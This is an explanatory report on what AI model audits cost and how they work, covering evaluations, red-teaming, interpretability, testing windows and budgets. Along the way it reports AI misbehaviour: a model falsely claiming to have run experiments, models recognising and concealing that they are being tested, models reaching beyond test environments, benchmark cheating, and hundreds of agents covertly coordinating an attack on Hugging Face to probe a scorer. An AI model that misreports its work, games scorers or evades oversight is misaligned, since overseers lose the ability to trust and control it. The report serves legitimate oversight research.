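# How much to spend on auditing an AI model, and which tests to spend it on

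## What a model audit consists of and what it uses up

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI model, or of its developer's claims about the model's safety, that ends in a stated finding. The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, test each new one for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour towards users and signs of aims that nobody intended. Outside organisations check part of that work and run their own tests.

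There is no agreement on how much the word "audit" should cover. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use it to mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its practices, based on deep access to non-public information. They argue that risk does not come from models alone. A model that passes every test can still do damage if thieves copy it or the company's own staff use it carelessly before release. Current practice is narrower, with most of the effort going into testing the model. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks go beyond particular technical claims to cover how a company runs itself.

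### Three ways of testing a model

A behavioural evaluation gives a model set tasks or prompts and scores what it does. Anthropic ran a simple one on a model it released in September 2026 under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company sent the model clearly harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model's answers did not help with the harm in 94.67% of cases when it ran without standing instructions, and in 99.53% in the consumer app, where such instructions precede every conversation. The harm rate (the share of trials in which a model does the harmful thing) was therefore about 5.3% in one setting and 0.5% in the other. These rates also depend on how the answers are marked. Anthropic's graders are strict on purpose, and they failed some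 answers that discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A behavioural evaluation can therefore measure how often a model does something, given a particular way of asking and a particular rule for marking.

Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other models, for inputs that make a model behave harmfully. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyber misuse and found no universal jailbreak, which is a single trick that unlocks forbidden help across many tasks. A successful attack proves that a determined person can get the model to behave harmfully, but finding none shows only that this team did not manage it in the hours it had.

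Interpretability analysis is the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents or why it acts as it does. Anthropic used a tool that translates the numbers active inside the model at a given word into ordinary English. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no means of running code. The tool's description of the model's internal state at that point included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A reader could tell from the session alone that the report was false, but the description also gives evidence on whether the model represented it as false while writing it. That description may be wrong, because it is itself the output of a trained model. Anthropic also applied the tool mostly to sessions that its monitoring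 had already flagged, so the results can help explain individual cases but cannot show how often such behavior occurs.

The methods a tester can use depend on what the tester can see. Black-box access means seeing only a model's outputs. White-box access adds its activations, the numbers it computes while working, or its weights, the numbers set during training. Behavioural evaluation and most red-teaming need only black-box access, while interpretability analysis needs white-box access. Access to the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, falls between the two. A developer may show this text to testers in full, in summary or not at all.

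The difference matters because models often notice they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of a test in its chain of thought in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. A tester who saw only Astra's outputs would have found the same low rates and had no reason to doubt them. Even the reasoning text can omit this awareness. Anthropic's readouts of Mythos 5.1's internals showed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but never mentioned it.

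### One release, from training to use

Testing starts long before a model is finished. Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Mythos 5.1, which are versions saved at different points in training, to see the trend as well as the final result. For some of the biological and chemical tests, it used an earlier version without the usual training to refuse, because refusals give little evidence of what a model could do. Anthropic also reviewed the training itself. Some of the practice environments for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic checked every environment in that group and removed the faulty ones from future training runs.

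Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it to customers, so the start of internal use is another point at which to test it. Before its staff can use a model of Astra's class, OpenAI now requires the model to pass alignment tests, which check whether it keeps to its developer's intentions and limits. Internal use is then restricted for a period.

Before release, Anthropic ran most of its evaluations on the final checkpoint. They included an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations, in which one model plays out scenarios with another and scores its conduct. Much of the evidence from this stage consists of counts of rollouts. A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at one task. Outside testers also evaluated the model during this period, and their findings informed the launch decision.

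The developer releases the model with a system card, a public document that describes the tests, the results and the safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and the company separately publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models. A card can change after publication. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and corrected the health scores in it on September 22 because it had set up those evaluations wrongly.

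After release, the focus shifts from test prompts to live use. A detector that reads Fable 5.1's activations screens all traffic for cyber-related content and passes what it flags to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. OpenAI monitors all outside use in which Astra operates software tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model rather than its users. Brundage and colleagues would go further and attach conditions to every audit finding, so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold. Developers constantly change models and the software around them, so an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks.

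### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the auditing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, which is practical because its staff have ready access to the model, the records and the engineers. But it also means the company is assessing its own work, and its launch depends on the result.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its practices. An embedded evaluator is one whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three possible jobs for third-party evaluators: confirming the developer's own results, testing the same claims by different methods, or supplying expertise the developer lacks.

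A single engagement can mix these. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and ran a few research tasks on it. But it based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its review was an informed second opinion, which is less than an audit as Brundage and colleagues use the term.

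Government institutes are the remaining group, and the UK AI Security Institute is the main example here. Its work on Astra is a good argument for letting outsiders choose their own methods. OpenAI had given the model extremely hard hacking exercises with an off-limits shortcut planted beside them, and Astra never attacked the shortcut. The institute built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and Astra targeted simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how much of this behavior came from Astra suspecting a simulation, which makes the 60 runs weaker evidence about real conduct, but OpenAI's test had not revealed the behavior. Anthropic similarly concedes that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations,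 caught the recent cases of its models reaching beyond their test environments.

### What the tests look for

Developers' tests fall mostly into four risk areas.

Everyday harms to users include bad responses to someone at risk of suicide, encouragement of disordered eating, false information and content unsuitable for minors. OpenAI tests for some of these with long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional dependence, and counts any message that breaks its policy as a failure. It deliberately picks difficult cases, so the failure rates do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

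Cyber misuse is the use of a model to break into computer systems. Testers first assess what the model can do with its safeguards off. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. The exploits targeted known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, running without some of its usual defences. Once a model is known to be this capable, the useful next test is red-teaming, which checks whether the safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum describes assessing capability first and protections second as general practice.

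Tests for biological and chemical misuse work the same way but rely much more on human judgement, because auditors can't build a weapon to check the model's advice. Anthropic asked specialists to work through scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third chemistry expert gave it 0.

Loss of control covers models that act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, by escaping a test environment, sabotaging work or evading oversight. This category includes the off-limits exercises that OpenAI and the UK institute gave Astra. It also includes measurements of how far a model could automate AI research, because research could then move too fast for people to supervise.

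Other lists group the risks differently. Gomez and colleagues report a common grouping of catastrophic risks that excludes everyday harms. Brundage and colleagues include everyday harms and add the theft of models and data, which testers can't detect by prompting a model.

### Five scarce resources

An audit uses money, computing power, expert hours, calendar time and access to the model. Any of these can limit the audit even when the others are plentiful, so a dollar figure describes an audit poorly.

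Money can buy much of the rest of what an audit needs, but only if it is available. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models, and paying more does not quickly produce another qualified team.

Computing power limits how large an automated test can be. To forecast how Astra would behave among its own engineers, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. This produced 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for the older model. A few hundred tasks would probably have produced none for either. Monitoring Astra after release also comes "with significant compute cost", according to OpenAI, and continues for as long as customers use the model.

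Expert time is scarce because machines now produce evidence much faster than people can read it. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts for its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1. Its experts read hundreds by hand and models helped review the rest, but the assessment still took "many person-days of expert time". Biology specialists are scarcer, and one planning exercise took five PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, for 16 hours.

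Calendar time is short because developers release major models every few months. Anthropic's *System Card* for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, dates from April 2026. The company introduced a 24-hour window for alignment tests before staff could use that model as an agent. *Section 4a* of an online summary of the card describes about a dozen lines of testing run in parallel, which found no coherent misaligned goals and missed the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic had several expert teams and full internal access, so time looks like the tightest constraint, although a longer run of the same tests might have missed those behaviours too. Making more time can set back the developer's work considerably. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls,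 and held back certain larger training runs for longer.

Access is the resource that only the developer can grant. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the natural comparison, and more staff or computing power would not have provided it, so Apollo had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5.

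### How much, and where

Anyone setting an audit budget has to decide how much testing a release needs and where to direct it. There are four main views on the second question. Some people favour broad automated testing, because many cheap tests cover more of the ways people use a model. Others would concentrate on rare, severe harms, because a single catastrophe could outweigh all the everyday failures together. A third group would pay for auditors to have access to the model's internals and the company, since outputs alone can mislead. A fourth would move spending from the weeks before launch to checks during training, when developers can still correct the causes of a fault, and after release, when they can see what the model does in real use.

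## What the tests cost for one release

Most of the cost of running an automated test is computing, which an auditor can estimate from a price list before the test begins. The costs of writing the test, having people attack a model, and studying its internals are harder to estimate because they are mainly for skilled labour.

### The formula, worked twice

AI companies charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. The cost of an automated evaluation is therefore:

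cost = tasks × repeats × checkpoints × tokens per rollout × price per token + grading

Repeats are the number of times the model attempts each task. Grading covers whatever marks the attempts, which is usually another model.

The price per token depends on how the token is used and how soon the job must run. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the comparison site ModelIndex, lists OpenAI's November 2026 prices for GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, including reasoning. Rereading text that the model has recently processed costs only $0.40 per million tokens, because OpenAI keeps the intermediate results in a cache. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory listing, adds that putting new text into the cache costs $10 per million tokens and that jobs that can wait run at half price.

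A short-answer safety benchmark might have 5,000 prompts, most of them harmful requests that the model should refuse. Running each prompt ten times on three checkpoints produces 150,000 answers. If a prompt averages 300 tokens and an answer, including its reasoning, averages 700, the 45 million input tokens cost $360 and the 105 million output tokens cost $4,200. A grader with the same token prices then reads each answer with the request and the marking rules, about 1,500 tokens, and writes a 200-token verdict. Grading adds $3,000, for a total of $7,560, or about half that if the tester can wait for the results. If longer reasoning raises the average answer to 7,000 tokens, the same benchmark costs about $45,000.

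The cost of a long agent task breaks down differently, because an agent re-reads much of its history before every step. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set a limit of 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that models try to break into, and averaged results over ten runs for most of the leading models. Suppose an agent uses all 100 million tokens in 1,000 steps. At each step it reads 95,000 tokens from the cache, takes in 4,000 new ones from its tools and writes 1,000. The cached reading costs $38, the new input $40 and the writing $40, for a total of $118 per run. Running ten such tasks ten times on each of three checkpoints takes 300 runs and costs $35,400. A grader that reads each transcript once, at about five million tokens per transcript, adds roughly $12,000, bringing the total to about $47,000.

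The token counts in both examples are assumptions, and the agent estimate is the less reliable one. Without the cache, each rollout would cost $832, about seven times as much. According to TrustList, the price of every input token also doubles when a request has more than 272,000 of them. The agent's cost therefore depends a lot on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its memory.

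Lowering the token limit saves money but changes what the test measures. AISI showed in 2026 that raising the limit changes an agent's measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A tester who sets the limit too low will tend to underestimate a dangerous ability, which is a worse error than overestimating it. AISI faced this trade-off on The Last Ones, where it gave several older models 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to the full 100 million.

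These are list prices, which include the developer's profit margin. A developer's direct costs for testing its own model are lower, but it can't use the same chips to serve customers or train its next model during the tests.

### What agent benchmarks have cost in practice

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models through nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. The average cost of a run through a benchmark ranged from $13 for the cheapest benchmark to over $450 for the most expensive. The team left one model out of the most expensive benchmark because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

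*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) breaks down the leaderboard's costs by run. The most expensive run cost $2,829, without discounts for cached text. It was one agent's attempt at GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The median GAIA run cost $140. Running all seven benchmarks listed in the paper once would cost about $790 at the median costs and about $7,630 at the highest.

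A more expensive test run does not always produce a better score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reports that the most expensive GAIA run used an agent with OpenAI's older o3 model and got 28.5% of the questions right. A different agent got 57.6% right for $1,686. On a web-browsing benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues paid $1,577 for one combination of model and scaffold and $171 for another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. A budget for agent tests based only on the model's price could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

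The $40,000 covers only computing, not the work of writing the nine benchmarks, building the software that runs them or checking the transcripts. Before that software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. The total also includes runs whose results the team had to throw away after discovering that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark itself.

It made that discovery by having a language model search the transcripts, which is a good reason to count transcript reading as part of grading. A score alone would not have revealed that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, either. Such behaviour is common, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

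### Paying for repeats

Most of the leaderboard's results came from single runs because the team could not afford more. Eight runs of everything would have cost roughly $320,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Extra runs can greatly change the results. On one customer-service benchmark the article cites, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

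An unchanged model will give different results from one run to the next. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 200 maths problems twice, using the setting that is supposed to make its answers repeatable. The verdict changed on 7.5% of the problems. Most of this came from servers processing many requests together, since sending them one at a time cut the changes in a similar comparison from 8% to 2%. A developer comparing two checkpoints on single runs could mistake differences of this size for an effect of training. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem and used the share that were correct, the verdict changed on only one problem.

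The checks that caught this and six other measurement errors cost $399 in total, and several were free because they reused existing results. But the model had only eight billion parameters, and the tasks were short. Repeats of short-answer tests are affordable even on the largest models. Repeats of long agent tasks quickly become the main expense, and these are the ones testers most often skip. Testers can save money by, for example, dropping uninformative tasks or stopping once an estimate is precise enough. AISI has released a tool for stopping this way.

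Developers already run tests on a much larger scale than the leaderboard does. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $100,000 at the leaderboard's average of $1.84 per rollout, not counting the other two models involved. Since OpenAI's coding tasks were probably longer than the leaderboard's average, the true cost could be several times higher.

Tests of whether a model can do AI research are even more expensive, because the agent has to run experiments. PaperBench asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Running each task once costs about $9,500, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. About $8,000 of that pays for the agent's work, and $1,320 pays for a cheap model to grade it against 8,316 criteria. Grading with a stronger model would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's work. Running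 each task eight times would cost about $76,000, even with the cheap grader. These figures use the prices of older models.

### A cyber range: cheap to run, expensive to build

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Zero Energy had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, broke into it in every completed run.

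Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's runs had a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The fastest run cost about $50. Twelve runs at the median price would cost roughly $2,000, less than the most expensive single pass through GAIA. Runs of the older GPT-6 Astra had a median cost of $429 and a median time of 42.6 hours.

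Lower prices explain only a small part of the difference in cost between the two models. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra*, so GPT-6.2 Astra is 20% cheaper per token. That alone would have brought $429 down to about $343. If AISI used list prices, the rest of the fall came from the newer model using fewer tokens or re-reading more of them from the cache. This fits the claim in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. A test can therefore become cheaper as models become more dangerous, because a capable attacker finishes sooner. The $168 is the median for successful runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and a failed run may keep adding to the cost until it reaches its limit.

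The $168 also excludes the cost of creating the Zero Energy range, which took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. If two people worked on it full-time for those five months, and an hour of expert time costs $200 including overheads, the range cost about $330,000, or some 165 times as much as the twelve runs. Both inputs are guesses, and the real team may well have been larger. But even if either guess is far off, building the range cost far more than running the test.

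Spreading that cost over many models would make it more affordable, and AISI expects to test other developers' models. But models quickly outgrow a test. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. Once every new model solves a range, AISI can still use it to confirm that a model is dangerous, but not to tell which of two models is more dangerous, so it has to build another.

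### People, and materials that people have to buy

The number of hours worked is the best starting point for estimating the cost of human red-teaming. At the same assumed rate of $200 an hour, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of attacks on Fable 5.1 cost about $15,000. If all ten participants worked throughout, the biology planning exercise took 160 hours of expert time and cost about $32,000.

Both estimates use published hours but an assumed hourly rate, and changing the rate would change them in proportion. A scarce specialist could easily charge twice as much. Neither estimate includes the cost of the developer's own staff, who have to recruit the experts, set up their access and interpret the results. Using the model costs little compared with the experts' pay. An expert would have to send GPT-6.2 Astra 25 million tokens of new input in an hour for the model to cost as much as they do.

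Some of this work is being automated. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and used its own attacking models to look for new ones. The cost of that part follows the formula for automated tests. People are still needed to think of attacks that machines haven't yet been taught to try, and 74 hours of a contractor's time costs less than many automated agent tests.

Cyber tests can also require buying unpublished software flaws. Published flaws are free, but a model may have read about them in training, so success on them is weaker evidence that it could find a new one. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a request to EquiStamp, a company that builds evaluations, for a harder version of a popular benchmark that would use serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that one such flaw can cost $50,000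 to $100,000 and that the company would have to compete with buyers such as the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of building the test.

Such a purchase also loses its value quickly. A responsible buyer would want to report the flaws so that the software's makers could fix them, and once published, the flaws could no longer serve as secret test items. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, which would save the money but point an attacking model at other people's software. Zero Energy suggests a safer approach. AISI planted no route into the network, so the models had to find one themselves. This tested something close to original discovery without the purchase of secret flaws, but took AISI months to build.

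### The cost of looking inside

The cheapest interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise one property from a model's activations, such as whether a request concerns hacking. Training one takes very little computing. Passing 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each through a model would cost $80 at GPT-6.2 Astra's input price, though OpenAI doesn't sell access to the model's activations. Nearly all the cost is the time of researchers, who must collect examples, train the probe and check that it detects the intended property and not something that occurs alongside it. Two researchers working for two weeks at $200 an hour would cost $32,000, but the headcount, time and rate are all assumptions.

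A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to break a model's activations down into a large number of features, many of which people can recognise as concepts. Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for, but they have to train the autoencoder on a huge quantity of activations and then work out what its features mean.

There is some public evidence on what this costs. When it released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its small open Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) said that training them had used about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, the nine-billion-parameter version. Converting this into dollars takes several steps:

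- Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about eight trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, this took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is about 6.5 × 10²².
- An H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in practice, so the work would take about 45,000 chip-hours.
- At $2.50 an hour, the rate that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* uses, the total is about $110,000.

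Storage may well have cost more. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost about $450,000 to store for one month at $20 per terabyte, a plausible price for cloud storage. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and has more than a trillion trained parameters in total. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it, which would cost $2.2 million a month at the same price. A large company pays less than this for its own disks, and a team can avoid much of the storage by recomputing activations whenever it needs them, though it then pays for more computation.

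How these numbers scale up to a frontier model is unclear. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of training one at $50 million to $100 million. If autoencoders again needed 15% as much computing as the model, they would cost $7.5 million to $15 million. An auditor would rarely need a set as complete as Gemma Scope, which is a general resource for other researchers and covers many parts of several models. An audit might study only a few layers of one. But further training changes a model's activations, so an autoencoder made for one checkpoint may need adjusting, or at least rechecking, for the next.

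The other large cost is researchers' time. Once the tool is ready, researchers still have to choose which transcripts to study, interpret the features and test their interpretations, for example by altering a feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. At $200 an hour, four researchers working for a month would cost about $128,000, and ten working for three months would cost about $1 million.

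### Estimates for one release

The table adds up these components for one release. A published entry is a cost taken directly from a source. A derived entry adds up published costs or multiplies them by a number of repeats, items or checkpoints. An assumed entry also depends on a guess, such as a token count, an hourly rate, a team size or the price of storage.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
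|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated behavioural evaluation** | | | |
| Short-answer benchmark | $8,000, assumed | $8,000, assumed | $45,000, assumed |
| Seven agent benchmarks | $790, derived | $61,000, derived | $183,000, derived |
| Long agent tasks | $2,000, derived | $47,000, assumed | $47,000, assumed |
| PaperBench | none | $9,500, published | $76,000, derived |
| Replay of 54,218 coding tasks | none | none | $100,000, derived |
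| Building a new cyber range | none | none | $330,000, assumed |
| Ten unpublished flaws | none | none | $750,000, derived |
| *Total* | *$10,000* | *$130,000* | *$1.5 million* |
| **Human red-teaming** | | | |
| Attack on safeguards, 74 hours | $15,000, assumed | $15,000, assumed | $15,000, assumed |
| Expert exercises, 160 hours each | none | $32,000, assumed | $384,000, assumed |
| *Total* | *$15,000* | *$47,000* | *$400,000* |
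| **Interpretability analysis** | | | |
| Researchers' time | $32,000, assumed | $128,000, assumed | $1 million, assumed |
| Training sparse autoencoders | none | $110,000, assumed | $7.5 million, assumed |
| Storing activations for a month | none | $450,000, assumed | $2.2 million, assumed |
| *Total* | *$32,000* | *$690,000* | *$11 million* |

The low estimate for agent benchmarks covers one pass at the median costs. The middle estimate covers eight passes at the highest costs, and the high estimate covers those eight passes on each of three checkpoints. The low estimate for long agent tasks covers twelve runs on an existing range at Zero Energy's median price. For red-teaming, the middle estimate includes one expert exercise, and the high estimate includes one in each of the four risk areas at each of three checkpoints.

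Building the range and buying the flaws make up about 70% of the high estimate for automated testing. A developer that shared those costs, or reused the results for several releases, would pay much less per model. The interpretability estimates are the least certain. The high one assumes a full set of autoencoders for a frontier model, which few audits would need. The three middle estimates add up to about $870,000, less than 2% of the cost of a $50 million training run.

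## What outside audits cost and how long they are given

An outside audit includes many of the tests priced above, plus work with no standard price, such as negotiating access, checking a company's records and agreeing on what the final report may reveal. Evaluators rarely publish their total costs. The public evidence is mainly some rough estimates from January 2026, the computing bill for one investigation, and the staffing and length of several newer engagements.

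### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence a reader can place in the findings. At level 1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole organisation. At level 3 they assume even less, and at level 4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

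Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain, and they think nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Prices for levels 1 and 2 are hard to check because evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see.

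At the $200 an hour assumed earlier, $300,000 to $600,000 pays for 1,500 to 3,000 hours of work. That is enough for a team of five to work for about two to four months, if none of the money goes to computing. The range is below the $870,000 middle estimate for all the tests on one release. The lower figure is plausible if a level 1 auditor checks selected claims and uses many of the developer's own results.

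Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general but want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. The higher price of level 2 may be less of an obstacle because one audit covers the whole company. A developer that releases four major models a year would pay $1.2 million to $2.4 million to audit all four at level 1, and a single level 2 audit might cost about the same.

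METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for which METR had access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. For this kind of risk, METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release. It has not said what the assessment cost.

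### The price of investigating one incident

The most detailed public case is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

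Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and methods in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them were METR employees, and the third was a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

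The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. Excluding these questions made the investigation manageable, but they are among the most important for preventing another attack.

The three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. METR took no payment. At $200 an hour, six eight-hour days would cost about $29,000 for all three. Even if they had worked full-time for the four weeks between the agreement and the report's publication on August 26, their time would have cost $96,000. On these assumptions, the credits made up at least four-fifths of the total, although they probably cost OpenAI less than their list price.

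Most of the computing went to reading transcripts. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens, so the researchers had other AI agents read them. Speed mattered as much as money, because on a two-day visit it makes a large difference to how often a team can correct a badly worded question and start again. OpenAI first limited the team to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally 400 million. If the average transcript had five million tokens, reading them all once would take about 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last.

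The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had, that it had found by searching for use of the agents' main message board. The researchers estimate that the full set captured just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

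The extra visits also corrected a basic mistake. The researchers had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. That agent had coordinated much of the group's work, so a report based on the first two days could have missed one of the most important agents.

Relying on AI to do the reading made the findings less certain. The researchers' agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. They thought a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done a similar investigation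 by hand in the time available.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report other than the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say they mentioned every redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some judgement calls in drafting. They stand by their conclusions, but readers should probably keep this worry in mind when they read the report's praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

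In a proposal published on October 14, 2026, METR estimated that a rigorous two-month assessment would cost over $10 million. If the Hugging Face team had kept using credits at the same daily rate for 60 days, the credits would have cost about $4 million. METR therefore seems to have assumed a larger team, more computing or both.

### How long testers get

Most outside testing happens in the weeks before a release, and testers usually have a few days or weeks. The table lists some of the known testing periods, roughly in order of release.

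| Model | Outside tester | Testing window |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | eight days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | ten business days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | three days |

SecureBio is a non-profit that specialises in biological risks. The evidence that testing windows are short is better than the evidence that they are still shrinking. The table seems to show them getting shorter, but it mixes testers with different jobs. METR's own windows fell from three weeks to two and then stayed there, since ten business days is two calendar weeks, and they come from two developers.

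Auditors can also spend part of their time on a version of the model that the developer soon replaces. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo received an early checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26. Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment, and said this was partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. More days with the same access might not have solved that problem.

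Short windows are a particular problem for long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy cyber range took 42.6 hours, so a tester with three days could finish one run and only part of a second. Running many copies at once gives a better estimate of how often the model succeeds, but the tester still doesn't have time to study the results, design a better test and run it. Testers have also complained about rate limits, which restrict how many copies they can run at once and how quickly they can analyse the results.

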